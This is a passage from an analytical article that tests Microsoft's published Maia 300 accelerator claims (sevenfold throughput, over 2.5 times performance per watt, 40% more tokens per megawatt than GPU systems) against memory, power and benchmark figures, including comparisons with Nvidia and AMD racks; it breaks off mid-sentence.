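Several of these improvements relieve the same memory shortage, so each helps less once another is in place. In the example with 100 GB of weights and 1 GB per conversation, moving from Maia 200 to Maia 300 multiplies throughput by 3.13. Staying on Maia 200 but storing weights and caches at three bits instead of four multiplies it by 1.62, because the smaller weights free up memory and each conversation uses less of it.

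Multiplying the two gives 5.07. Working through the combined case gives 4.72:

- Maia 200 at four bits holds 116 conversations and produces 3,759 tokens per second.
- Maia 300 at three bits holds 284 conversations and produces 17,750.

The product is too high because smaller weights leave Maia 200 less short of memory, which reduces the advantage of Maia 300's larger memory. Spreading the weights over more accelerators has the same effect. Once each accelerator holds only a few gigabytes of weights, shrinking the weights further makes little difference, but compressing the caches still matters.

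Memory improvements can also shift the bottleneck to compute. Maia 300 has 2.57 times the bandwidth of Maia 200 but at most 1.36 times the compute, so it can perform only about half as many operations per byte of memory traffic. It will therefore reach its compute limit with fewer users. Beyond that point, further savings in memory traffic no longer raise throughput, so multiplying the memory improvements together would increasingly overstate the total gain.

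### Prefill and mixed work

For prefill, the gain should be much smaller. If computing power is the limit, each accelerator can be up to 1.36 times as fast, and a rack up to 2.7 times as fast. Switching from eight-bit to four-bit arithmetic could double the rack figure to 5.4, but the same switch is possible on Maia 200.

Real services need both phases. Suppose a service on Maia 200 spends 30% of its accelerator time on prefill and 70% on decode. On Maia 300, prefill runs 1.36 times as fast and decode 3.5 times, so the same work takes

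$$\frac{0.3}{1.36} + \frac{0.7}{3.5} = 0.42$$

of the original accelerator time. The overall gain is 2.4 per accelerator, or 4.8 per rack. Prefill would also grow from 30% of the accelerator time to just over half. For the whole service to reach seven times per rack, decode would have to become almost 11 times as fast per accelerator.

The sevenfold figure therefore probably describes decode alone, or work with short prompts and long replies. Reasoning models fit that pattern because they often write thousands of tokens before they answer. A service that summarises long documents has long prompts and short replies, so it would gain much less.

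Microsoft's plan to separate prefill from decode makes the sevenfold figure harder to interpret. A rack that only does decode depends on other racks to process the prompts. If the figure applies to such a rack, it excludes the prefill hardware, and a customer who needs seven times the output would have to expand prefill separately.

### The missing test conditions

Peddie, Chiappetta and Deutscher all report the figure without the test behind it. Microsoft would need to disclose at least the following before anyone could reproduce or properly judge it:

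- The language model, including its size and whether it uses experts, and the number of accelerators that share a copy.
- The lengths of the prompts and replies, and whether "tokens" covers only the ones generated or also those in the prompt.
- The number format on each side. If Maia 200 ran at eight bits and Maia 300 at four, the gain with negligible weights would be 5.1 per accelerator and just over 10 per rack, half of it due to the format.
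- The interactivity. At best, seven is the ratio at one point on the frontier that Dighe and Levin described, and the two racks may not even have been at the same point.
- The software. *The economics of speculative decoding* explains a technique in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. The checking is nearly free while an older type of model is limited by memory. Using it on only one of the racks would distort the comparison.

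It is also unclear whether Microsoft measured or simulated the result. The picture at the top of Borkar and Dighe's post shows a prototype chip, judging by its file name, so Microsoft probably had working silicon by October. It could have tested a few chips and scaled the result up to 96. That would be a reasonable way to estimate decode speed, but Microsoft would learn little from it about the network, which has to carry much more traffic in a full rack than in a single tray.

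"Up to" adds another uncertainty, because it gives the best case but not the range. Chip companies often publish best cases well above what the memory specifications suggest. Elmeleegy reports up to 30 times the throughput per dollar between two generations of Nvidia hardware, on a test of AI agents, with only about 3% more memory capacity per GPU. Microsoft's sevenfold claim is fairly modest by comparison, and the new racks' bandwidth alone accounts for about a fivefold increase when memory is the limit.

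## More than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200

Microsoft also compares the two racks' performance per watt, where the gain is "more than 2.5 times" rather than "up to seven times". The gain is smaller because the new rack draws far more power. It holds twice as many accelerators, and each uses more electricity.

The gain per watt is the gain in throughput divided by the increase in power. If one test produced both figures, the increase in power follows:

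$$\frac{7}{2.5} = 2.8$$

Because Microsoft says "more than" 2.5 times the performance per watt, a Maia 300 rack would then draw at most 2.8 times as much power as a Maia 200 rack. Peddie puts the Maia 300 rack at up to 167 kW, so a Maia 200 rack would draw at least 60 kW.

Which figure matters more depends on whether a data centre is short of floor space or electricity. Replacing each old rack with a new one could give up to seven times the tokens in the same space. But a new rack uses almost three times the power of an old one, so if electricity is the limit, the gain is closer to 2.5 times.

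### The old rack's power

Microsoft's technical accounts of Maia 200 don't include a rack power figure to compare with the 60 kW. Dighe and Levin say only that the system follows the same rack and power standards as Azure's GPU systems. The table shows how the gain in performance per watt depends on Maia 200's rack power, assuming seven times the throughput and 48 accelerators in the Maia 200 rack.

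| Maia 200 rack | Per accelerator | Increase in power | Gain per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kW | 1.04 kW | 3.3 times | 2.1 |
| 60 kW | 1.25 kW | 2.8 times | 2.5 |
| 70 kW | 1.46 kW | 2.4 times | 2.9 |
| 80 kW | 1.67 kW | 2.1 times | 3.4 |

"More than 2.5" suggests a gain between 2.5 and 3, because Microsoft would probably have advertised three if the gain were at least that large. A gain in that range would put the old rack's power at 60 to 72 kW, which is consistent with the rough estimate of 63 kW from the chip ratings.

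At 60 to 72 kW, each tray of four accelerators would have 2 to 3 kW for everything except the accelerators. That would have to cover the tray's host processor and its share of switches, fans and power-conversion losses. According to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*, each tray has only one host processor, Microsoft's Cobalt 200. A Maia 300 rack has about 3 kW per tray left over by the same calculation, so 2 kW may be realistic even though it sounds generous.

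### The same check for one chip

Xu and colleagues give Maia 200 a thermal design power of 750 W, and Schilling reports 1 kW for Maia 300. That is an increase of a third. Each new accelerator should produce about 3.5 times as many tokens, so the gain per watt is

$$\frac{3.5}{1{,}000/750} \approx 2.6$$

This fits the claim, but only narrowly. Schilling's 1 kW is a round number. At 950 W the gain would be 2.8, and at 1,050 W it would be exactly 2.5. The gain also depends on the power consumption of Maia 200, which heise online gives only as "under 900 watts". If Maia 200 drew 900 W, the gain would be 3.15, and "more than 2.5" would be a surprisingly low figure to claim.

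The chip check agrees with the 63 kW rack estimate but doesn't independently confirm it. The estimate assumes that accelerators use the same share of power in both racks, so the gain per watt must be the same for the chip and the rack. An independent test would need the measured power of the Maia 200 rack.

Microsoft did not define "performance". Maia 300 is rated for up to 36% more computing power than Maia 200 and uses 33% more electrical power, so its peak compute per watt is only 1.02 times Maia 200's. Its memory bandwidth per watt is 1.93 times Maia 200's. Since neither ratio reaches 2.5, "performance" almost certainly means tokens or some similar measure of output.

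### Chip, rack and data centre

An efficiency figure depends on the power boundary. Suppose a Maia 300 produces 11,750 tokens per second, as in the earlier invented example.

| Power boundary | What it includes | Power per accelerator | Tokens per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | The accelerator package | 1.00 kW | 11.8 |
| Rack | Also hosts, switches, storage and other rack equipment | 1.74 kW | 6.8 |
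| Data centre | Also cooling and power losses in the building | 2.09 kW | 5.6 |

The last row assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, meaning that the building draws 1.2 W for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Microsoft has not given a PUE for its Maia 300 sites, so 1.2 is only an example.

About 2 kW per accelerator is a realistic figure for a whole building, though. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimates that the GPU building at one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites has about 300 MW for more than 150,000 Nvidia GB200-generation GPUs. That is just under 2 kW per GPU, although it is unclear how much of the 300 MW is for cooling.

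A vendor that wants to report a high number of tokens per joule has a reason to count only the chip's energy use. A ratio between two systems depends less on that choice. If both Maia generations run in buildings with a PUE of 1.2, the building overhead cancels and the gain per watt stays the same. Power used by the rest of the rack also cancels if it adds the same percentage to both.

Cooling can affect the comparison between the two generations, because Microsoft can install either one in air-cooled or liquid-cooled buildings. Peddie reports that liquid cooling removes more than 80% of Maia 300's heat while air cools the memory and storage, so up to 33 kW per rack still goes into the air.

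If Microsoft compared Maia 200 in an older building with a PUE of 1.3 to Maia 300 in a new one with a PUE of 1.1, a 2.6-fold gain in performance per watt at the rack would become a 3.1-fold gain at the data centre. The difference between the two gains would come entirely from the building.

Peddie reports the 2.5 figure in a sentence about full racks, so it most naturally refers to racks. We can't confirm this by calculation, because the chip ratings give almost the same ratio.

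### Maximum and typical draw

The power figures so far are ceilings. Peddie says a rack draws "up to" 167 kW, and thermal design power is the amount of heat the cooling must be able to remove. Actual draw is often lower. During decode, for example, the arithmetic units are partly idle, so they use less power.

Planners still have to reserve the maximum unless they can limit it. A data centre with 100 MW for its racks can power 598 Maia 300 racks at 167 kW each. If the racks drew 130 kW on average, they would use 78 MW and leave 22 MW unused. On its developer site, Nvidia describes how fixed allowances leave power unused in this way, and offers software that continuously reassigns that power to GPUs.

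There are two sensible ways to calculate tokens per watt. Dividing by reserved power shows how many tokens a building with a fixed grid connection can produce, while dividing by the power drawn shows how much electricity each token uses. Microsoft could have used either for its figure of more than 2.5 times.

Using actual power instead of rated power changes the gain only if the two racks run at different fractions of their rated power. If Maia 200 drew 90% of its rated power in the test and Maia 300 drew 75%, a gain of 2.6 times at rated power would be about 3.1 times at actual power. If the percentages were swapped, it would be about 2.2 times.

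The second case seems more likely for decode. Maia 300 gains much more bandwidth than compute, so its arithmetic units should spend less time waiting than Maia 200's, and the chip should run closer to its maximum power. The gain measured from electricity used would then be somewhat smaller than the gain calculated from the power ratings. Microsoft can also lower the compute clock on Maia 200 chips that only generate tokens, and if it did so in the test, the measured gain would be smaller still.

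### Where the saving could come from

At 2.5 times the tokens per watt, each token takes 60% less energy. The chip-level gain of 2.6 times is the product of two factors, both due to memory.

The larger part of the gain in performance per watt is the 1.93-fold rise in bandwidth per watt. Dividing each chip's total power by its bandwidth gives 107 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte for Maia 200 and 56 for Maia 300. The other part, a factor of 1.36, is throughput that the higher bandwidth doesn't explain. If it comes from the larger memory, the chip gets more tokens from each byte it reads because more conversations share each reading of the model's weights.

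HBM4 probably accounts for much of the improvement per byte. Each HBM4 stack on Maia 300 provides 2.25 TB/s, up from 1.17 TB/s for each HBM3e stack on Maia 200. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as HBM3e, so each line runs at about 9 gigabits per second on both chips. Adding lines generally takes less energy per bit than making each line faster.

Energy per bit matters a lot at these speeds. If memory took 4 picojoules to deliver a bit, a plausible figure, reading at full speed would use 224 W on Maia 200 and 576 W on Maia 300, which is more than half of the new chip's power. Cutting the energy per bit by a quarter would reduce the 576 W to 432 W and free 144 W for everything else.

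The four compute chiplets benefit from a newer manufacturing process. TSMC advertises its two-nanometre process as using 25 to 30% less power than its three-nanometre process at the same speed. This saving does not apply to the memory or to the supporting chiplets that Microsoft makes on a three-nanometre process.

Shorter data paths also save energy, since moving a number across a chip can take more energy than doing arithmetic on it. But Maia 200 already had many of these savings. Dighe and Levin describe how it can read data from HBM once and send copies to several parts of the chip. Xu and colleagues explain that software controls its SRAM directly, which avoids the circuits an ordinary cache needs to track its contents. They put the area and energy overhead of those circuits at around 30 to 35%. These features can explain a gain over Maia 200 only if Maia 300 improves on them.

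Maia 300 may be less efficient than Maia 200 in one respect, because it relies more on switches. In January, Dighe and Levin argued that sending all local traffic through switches adds delay and uses more power, and that Maia 200's direct links between the four accelerators in a tray gave better performance per watt. Microsoft may have judged that a group of 96 well-connected accelerators was worth the extra power. The greater use of switches could be one reason the new rack has so much power left over for equipment other than accelerators.

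Narrower number formats save energy because the chip moves less data and uses fewer circuits for arithmetic. Maia 200 runs six-bit arithmetic no faster than eight-bit, but Xu and colleagues say six-bit uses significantly less energy because the chip switches off unneeded circuits. If Microsoft used narrower formats on Maia 300 than on Maia 200, part of the 2.5-times improvement comes from representing the model less precisely.

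### Whether the two figures belong together

The "up to seven" and "more than 2.5" figures may describe different workloads, in which case dividing one by the other gives the wrong power ratio. If Microsoft measured the 2.5 figure on a workload where the new rack produced only six times as many tokens as the old one, the new rack would draw at most 2.4 times as much power, and the old rack would draw at least 70 kW.

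The "more than 2.5" figure is probably a best case, or close to one, like the figure of seven times the throughput. If the old rack draws 63 kW, 2.5 times the performance per watt requires 6.7 times the throughput. If that were the minimum across many kinds of work, and the maximum were seven times, the new rack would have to be between 6.7 and seven times as fast at everything. Its specifications make that very unlikely.

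Prefill speed is limited by computing power, so the new rack should be at most 2.7 times as fast, while its maximum power is also about 2.7 times as high. At rated power, prefill performance per watt therefore barely improves. The real gain may be larger, because prefill uses memory less heavily and memory is likely to account for much of Maia 300's power. For the earlier example of a service that spends 30% of its accelerator time on prefill and 70% on decode, performance per watt would be about 1.8 times as high, based on the ratings.

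## Forty per cent more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems

The 40% figure compares Maia 300 with GPUs, which Microsoft could buy instead, so it bears most directly on whether the chip is worth building. Microsoft has given less detail about this comparison than about the other two, which are with its own Maia 200.

### A forecast in several wordings

Microsoft states the advantage in tokens per megawatt in its launch material, and Nadella promised "40% more tokens per watt" on X, which is the same ratio. One press version, "40% better efficiency than competing systems", is looser because efficiency could also mean tokens per dollar and "competing systems" would include chips that are not GPUs. Chiappetta wrote "competing GPU solutions", omitting Microsoft's word "leading", so the comparison could include weaker GPUs.

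Microsoft's phrase "leading GPU-based systems" is ambiguous because it is plural. The 40% could be Maia 300's lead over the best of these systems or over their average. If it is over the average, the lead over the best system might be much smaller. Suppose three GPU systems produce 3, 4 and 5 tokens per joule. A chip 40% ahead of their average produces 5.6, which is only 12% more than the best of them.

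Microsoft presents the figure as a forecast. It has not said how much of the forecast comes from simulation and how much from prototype chips.

Microsoft may have better evidence for the GPU half of the comparison, because it already runs large numbers of GPUs and can measure their output and power. If so, the 40% figure compares a projection for Maia 300 with a measurement of GPU systems. Projections can easily omit ordinary losses such as network delays and uneven loads. If Microsoft assumed that Maia 300 would reach 75% of its peak memory bandwidth and the finished racks reached 65%, a 40% lead would shrink to 21%. Maia 300 could also do better than projected, since programmers usually keep speeding up a new chip after its launch.

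Microsoft qualifies the sevenfold throughput figure with "up to", but not the 40% figure. It may therefore mean the 40% as a typical result rather than a best case, although it has not said so.

### What a 40% advantage would be worth

If the figure holds, Maia 300 racks would need about 71% as much power as the GPU systems to produce the same number of tokens. A million Maia 300 accelerators would need about 1.7 GW, and GPUs would need about 2.4 GW to match their output.

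The saving on electricity alone would not be a strong reason to design a chip. Running 0.7 GW of extra equipment all year takes about 6 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $430 million at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is $430 a year for each of the million accelerators, a small sum compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a leading GPU costs.

The stronger case for the metric is that power limits how much capacity a cloud company can add. A company can often buy racks sooner than it can get a new grid connection. Until it gets one, the only way to serve more users from a site that already uses all its power is to produce more tokens from each megawatt. Microsoft plans its rollout in gigawatts, according to the headline of Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts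 AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026) argues that power, once a matter for the people who run the buildings, has become a factor in choosing a computing platform.

Tokens per megawatt is therefore a sensible measure for a site that is short of power, but it is less useful when something else is scarce. If Microsoft could get enough electricity but not enough HBM4, it would care more about tokens per gigabyte of memory. The measure also leaves out hardware prices, so a chip could lead on tokens per megawatt and still produce more expensive tokens.

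The gain for a whole data centre would be smaller than 40% unless Maia 300 replaced all of its GPUs. If Maia racks used 60% of a site's power and the rest of the equipment stayed the same, the site's total output would rise by 24%.

Customers might not notice the efficiency gain. Frontier points out that a provider can become more efficient without lowering prices, improving the service or offering more capacity, and it advises companies not to calculate savings from Microsoft's figures.

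### The missing conditions

The trade publication TechTarget was more specific than the practitioners whose doubts InfoQ reported. According to Frontier, it criticized Microsoft's comparisons for lacking reproducible details of the models, the targets for latency (how long users wait) and the measurement assumptions. The 40% figure is missing at least seven details, and each could change the result.

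A 40% lead would be unremarkable over a GPU from 2024 but a considerable achievement over the best GPU of 2027. Memory bandwidth gives a rough idea of the kind of system Microsoft may be comparing against. A Maia 300 rack can read about 1,730 TB/s from memory on 167 kW, or 10.3 GB/s per watt. If memory limits both systems and both use the same share of their bandwidth, a GPU rack that Maia 300 beats by 40% would have about 7.4 GB/s per watt.

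Maia 300 has high bandwidth relative to its computing power, which should suit models with large KV caches. For a model with a very compact cache and many users, a GPU with more computing power per watt could match or beat Maia 300.

A difference in number format could explain some or all of the 40% lead. If Microsoft ran the model at four bits on Maia 300 and eight bits on the GPUs, that difference would at least double Maia's output wherever memory is the limit. With both systems using the same format, Maia 300 would then be at least 30% behind, since 1.4 divided by two is 0.7. Storing conversations at three bits on Maia 300 and four on the GPUs could account for a factor of up to 1.33, which would reduce the lead to as little as 5%.

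Microsoft could defend unequal formats by showing that both systems gave equally good answers, but some customers want longer number formats for quality. NAND Research warned that teams who need 16-bit inference might find Maia 200 too slow and have to use more expensive GPUs. If Maia 300 also emphasises short formats, a 16-bit comparison would probably favour it less.

**The context length.** Long prompts add prefill work, which depends mostly on computing power. Suppose a GPU system spends 30% of its time on prefill and 70% on decode. Suppose also that Maia 300, at the same power, is 40% faster at decode but 20% slower at prefill. The same work would take

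$$\frac{0.3}{0.8} + \frac{0.7}{1.4} = 0.875$$

of the time, for an overall lead of 14%. The two speeds are invented, but the example shows how a true figure for decode could overstate the gain for a service with long prompts.

In the earlier example with 100 GB of weights, Maia 300's advantage over Maia 200 rose from about threefold to almost 16-fold when Maia 200 had to match its interactivity, or reply speed. Similarly, a GPU with faster memory than Maia 300 could gain on it as the required reply speed rises.

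The lead also depends on which software version the GPUs ran, because GPUs get faster after launch as programmers improve their software. If the GPU system in Microsoft's comparison became 20% faster by the time Maia 300 entered service, the lead would fall from 40% to 17%. Microsoft's engineers can tune the software for both systems, but they have more reason to tune it for their own chip.

The size of the lead depends on whether power is measured at the chip or the rack. Frontier reports that Microsoft puts the Maia 300 chip at 950 W, slightly less than the 1 kW in Schilling's headline. At 950 W, the accelerators would use about 55% of the rack's 167 kW. If the accelerators in the GPU system used 70% of their rack's power, a 40% lead in tokens per watt of chip power would be only 9% when measured on rack power. A 40% lead on rack power would correspond to almost 80% on chip power.

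Microsoft's tokens-per-megawatt figure could count the power used by whole racks or buildings, or only by the chip. The unit suggests racks or buildings, since Microsoft buys power at that scale, but multiplying a chip's tokens per watt by a million would also give tokens per megawatt.

Small mismatches could produce the whole advantage. If three independent choices each favoured Maia 300 by 12%, together they would make it look 40% better than an equally efficient GPU system (1.12³ ≈ 1.40). There is no evidence that Microsoft did this, and some choices could have favoured the GPUs, whose software is more mature. But several of these conditions can change the result by much more than 40%, so the figure means little unless they are known.

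### Why only GPUs

The 40% claim for Maia 300 is a comparison with "GPU-based" systems, so it doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, two of the main alternatives to Nvidia's hardware. Guthrie's January post compared Maia 200 with both.

Microsoft may have innocent reasons for comparing Maia 300 with GPUs rather than TPUs. It would otherwise install GPUs, so they are the relevant baseline for its own decision. It also has GPUs in its data centres, where it can measure their tokens and electricity use. For a TPU, it would have to estimate both or rent the hardware from a competitor, and renters do not normally have access to power readings.

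It is also possible that Maia 300 compares less well with Google's or Amazon's newest chips. Microsoft's 40% claim compares it only with GPU systems, so it doesn't settle the question. Press reports that say "competing systems" instead make a broader claim than Microsoft did.

### Checking the figure against 2.5 and 1.7

Microsoft says Maia 300 should produce 1.4 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPU systems and deliver more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200. Nadella said Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs. If "performance" means tokens, and all three ratios describe the same work and the same GPUs, any two of them determine the third.

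Let the GPU system produce 1 unit of tokens per watt. Maia 300 then produces 1.4 units, which is more than 2.5 times what Maia 200 produces. So Maia 200 produces less than

$$\frac{1.4}{2.5} = 0.56$$

units, which makes it at least 44% worse than the GPUs. Nadella's figure makes it up to 70% better. The two results differ by a factor of three (1.7/0.56 ≈ 3.0).

Multiplying the efficiency claims gives the same contradiction. If Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as the GPUs and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be 4.25 times as efficient as the GPUs. Microsoft would be unlikely to advertise a 40% gain if it expected more than a fourfold improvement.

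The hedges don't resolve the conflict between these figures. "More than 2.5" means Maia 200's efficiency is below 0.56 times that of the GPUs. "Up to 1.7" allows lower values, but even a Maia 200 that only matched the GPUs would be too efficient to fit the other two figures. The figures must therefore differ in their baselines, workloads or methods of measurement.

**Newer GPUs in the 40% comparison.** The most natural explanation is that Microsoft compared Maia 200 with the GPUs that ran the same features before it, and Maia 300 with the GPUs it will compete against in 2027. This would be a full explanation only if the newer GPUs produced at least three times as many tokens per watt as the older ones. That is a large gain for one generation, because newer GPUs usually draw more power as well as working faster, but it is plausible over two generations with a move from eight-bit to four-bit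 numbers.

The 1.7 comparison may rest on work that favours the chip. Nadella's figure covers only certain features, and Chiappetta describes Maia 200 as running "limited Microsoft Copilot workloads", so Microsoft still chooses which jobs to give it. If Microsoft started with the jobs that suit the chip best, as a sensible operator would, the figure would be accurate for those jobs but too high for the rest. The August paper's 15% energy saving, or about 1.18 times the work per joule, may be closer to the average.

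The 40% and the 2.5-fold gain over Maia 200 may describe different mixes of prefill and decode. The 2.5-fold gain is probably for work that is mostly decode. In the earlier example of a service with 30% prefill, the gain per watt was about 1.8-fold. If the 40% describes a whole service of that kind, Maia 200 would produce 1.4/1.8 = 0.78 units instead of 1.4/2.5 = 0.56.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The table shows how much better the GPUs in the 40% comparison would have to be than those in the Maia 200 comparison, depending on which figures apply.

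| Assumption | Maia 200 against the GPUs in the 40% claim | Maia 200 against the GPUs in Microsoft's Maia 200 claim | Required difference between the GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published figures | 0.56 | 1.7 | 3.0 times |
| Typical saving of 15% instead of the best case | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.1 times |
| Mixed service instead of mostly decode | 0.78 | 1.7 | 2.2 times |
| Both changes | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.5 times |

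With both changes, the newer GPUs need to be only about 1.5 times as efficient as the older ones, which a single generation could achieve. The three figures can all be true, but only if the comparisons used different GPUs, different work or both.

Differences in how Microsoft measured power could also account for part of the gap. Counting only the chips for Maia 200 and whole racks for Maia 300 might contribute a factor of about 1.3, if the GPU racks are like those in the earlier power example. How Microsoft divides its traffic could matter too. A lightly loaded rack still draws a good part of its full power, so it produces fewer tokens per watt. If Microsoft kept its Maia 200 racks busy and sent only the overflow to GPUs, Maia 200 would look better in production even if both were equally efficient at full load.

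If the 40% baseline really is a newer and better GPU, the figure is more impressive than it looks beside Nadella's 1.7. Microsoft's lead over GPUs may be shrinking, because GPUs are improving quickly, but the difference between 70% and 40% does not show this without a common baseline.

### Outside assessments

Peddie, whose firm Jon Peddie Research follows the graphics-chip industry, called the announcement "a plan with specifications attached". He found that the memory specifications explain much of the gain over Maia 200 and suit the kind of work Microsoft has in mind. This supports the figures that compare the two Maia chips. It gives less support to the 40% figure, because the same check would require the specifications of the GPU system, which Microsoft has not named.

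Peddie also pointed to Ignite, Microsoft's conference in November, as the next event to watch. Of the missing details, the GPU's name and the reply speed would probably help most. Outsiders could use the name to look up the GPU's memory bandwidth and power, and the reply speed to estimate how many users each system could serve at once.

A single percentage may not describe Maia 300's advantage over GPU systems. StorageReview's *Maia 200 Signals Microsoft's Push Toward Custom Silicon for AI Inference* summarises Microsoft's message at the Maia 200 launch as being that no single kind of infrastructure suits every job. If so, the advantage should also vary by job, and 40% would be one value from a range that Microsoft has not published.

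Frontier recommends keeping published specifications, vendors' performance claims and customers' own measurements separate, and relying only on the measurements to judge whether a service is worth its price. Customers will be able to make only some of those measurements for Maia 300, because Microsoft intends, at least for now, to run its own services on the chips rather than rent them out directly. A company could time the replies from a Microsoft service and add up what it paid, but it could not find out how much power the racks drew.

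## Which GPU system the 40% could refer to

By October 2026, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, its successor Vera Rubin NVL72, and AMD's Helios could all fairly be called "leading GPU-based systems". Each is a rack with 72 GPUs, but they differ widely in memory speed and power, so a 40% lead over one would mean something quite different from a 40% lead over another.

### The candidates

The GB300 NVL72 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia lists 20 TB of memory per rack and up to 576 TB/s of bandwidth, or 8 TB/s per GPU. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* puts typical rack power at 132 to 140 kW, citing a brochure from the server maker Supermicro. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW per GPU, including each GPU's share of the host processors, network cards and cooling, which comes to about 153 kW for 72 GPUs. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft is among the companies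 rolling out these racks for production inference, so Microsoft should have its own measurements of them.

Vera Rubin NVL72 has about the same amount of memory, 20.7 TB, but it is HBM4 and much faster. Nvidia's product page now lists bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s per rack and 19.2 TB/s per GPU. In mid-August it listed 1,580 TB/s and 22 TB/s, according to the cloud vendor Spheron. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* attributes a lower target to production limits at the memory suppliers. Deutscher was probably using the older 22 TB/s figure when writing that Maia 300 had about 20% less bandwidth than Rubin. Maia 300's 18 TB/s is only 6% less than the current 19.2 TB/s.

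Rubin's power is harder to determine. Nvidia says that a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU and 180 kW for a rack of 72. That count assumes the use of MaxLPS, Nvidia's power-sharing software. Koparkar (2026) wrote in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that MaxLPS lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs in the same power budget, so without it the allowance could be as high as 3.5 kW per GPU. In a November benchmark, Nvidia (2026) reported 100.89 kW for 32 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to 227 kW for 72.

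A figure of 166 kW per rack also circulates, though Spheron lists it among numbers people should stop repeating. It may cover only the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the power rating of each Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kW, and 72 GPUs at 2.3 kW each come to 165.6 kW.

In July, before Microsoft announced Maia 300, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin racks were running at Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Oracle and Nebius.

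AMD's Helios has the most memory of the three. AMD lists up to 31 TB of memory and 1,670 TB/s of memory bandwidth for a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, or about 23 TB/s per GPU. AMD's summary does not include rack power, but Tom's Hardware cited a projection of around 1.7 kW per GPU, or 122 kW for 72. GPUs account for about three-quarters of the power in a GB300 rack. If the share is the same in Helios, the rack draws about 165 kW. The same method gives about 224 kW for Vera Rubin, close to the 227 kW from the benchmark, so the method seems reasonable.

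Reports disagree about when customers can get Helios. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* says that AMD has it in production, with deployments starting in the second half of 2026. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* says that engineering samples are due in that period, with mass production in the second quarter of 2027. On either schedule, Microsoft probably had few or no Helios racks to measure by October.

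| | Maia 300 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators per rack | 96 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per rack | 27.6 TB | 20 TB | 20.7 TB | Up to 31 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,728 TB/s | Up to 576 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | Up to 1,670 TB/s |
| Rack power | Up to 167 kW | 132 to 140 kW | 180 to 227 kW, inferred | About 165 kW, estimated |
| Availability | From 2027 | In service | In production, with racks running by July 2026 | Late 2026 or 2027 |

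### Nvidia's figures per megawatt

Nvidia also advertises gains in tokens per megawatt, and they are far larger than Microsoft's 40%. Before Rubin's launch, Nvidia projected up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models, and three measured results followed.

| Month in 2026 | Baseline | Model and work | Tokens per second per user | Vera Rubin's gain per megawatt |
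| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | GB200 NVL72 | DeepSeek-R1, run by CoreWeave | Not stated | 10 times |
| August | GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding sessions | 160 | Up to 30 times |
| November | GB300 NVL72 | Kimi K3, coding and business workflows | At least 50 | 11 times |

The July result came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. The headline of Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, gives it as 800,000 tokens per second against 80,000 "at The Same 150MW". The slide reproduced in the article gives those figures *per megawatt*, which would make the total output at 150 MW 150 times what the headline states. The slide is almost certainly right, since the November result for Rubin, on a different model, was about 410,000 tokens per second per megawatt.

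Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* says the tenfold gain held across the full Pareto frontier, the curve of the best throughput available at each reply speed. A single ratio holding along the whole curve would be unusual.

For the August result, Nvidia used AgentX, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that replays recorded sessions of an AI coding agent. The replay keeps the original prompt and reply lengths, and the pauses while the agent used other software. Nvidia ran the test itself and published the Rubin figures as a preview, before SemiAnalysis had reviewed them. Nvidia divided throughput by provisioned (reserved) power.

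The November result is from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Nvidia published enough detail to recalculate it, although the Rubin half was still provisional:

- The 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.89 kW, or 410 per kilowatt.
- The 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kW, or 37 per kilowatt.

The elevenfold gain is 410 divided by 37. Per GPU, the gain is 28-fold, because each Rubin GPU used about two and a half times as much power as each GB300 GPU.

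Nvidia's article describes its power figures inconsistently, as "provisioned power" in the text and "operating power" in the footnote. Sixty kilowatts for 48 GPUs is 1.25 kW each, which is less than the 1.4 kW rating of a GB300 GPU alone, before counting host processors or switches. The GB300 figure therefore looks more like the draw of a lightly loaded or power-limited system than the power provisioned for a whole system. It is also the less flattering choice for Nvidia's new product, Rubin, whose lead would be 19-fold instead of 11-fold if GB300 were counted at SemiAnalysis' 2.12 kW per GPU.

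### How one pair of systems can yield 10 and 30

The July and August figures compare slightly different pairs of systems, because CoreWeave's baseline was the older GB200. But the November figure uses GB300, so Nvidia has published gains of about 11 and up to 30 for the same two systems.

The required reply speed can account for a difference of this size. If each user must receive $s$ tokens per second, an accelerator with memory bandwidth $B$ can read at most $B/s$ bytes per step. It has to read its share of the weights, $W$, in every step, and can use the rest for conversations of size $K$. As long as the conversations fit in memory, total throughput is

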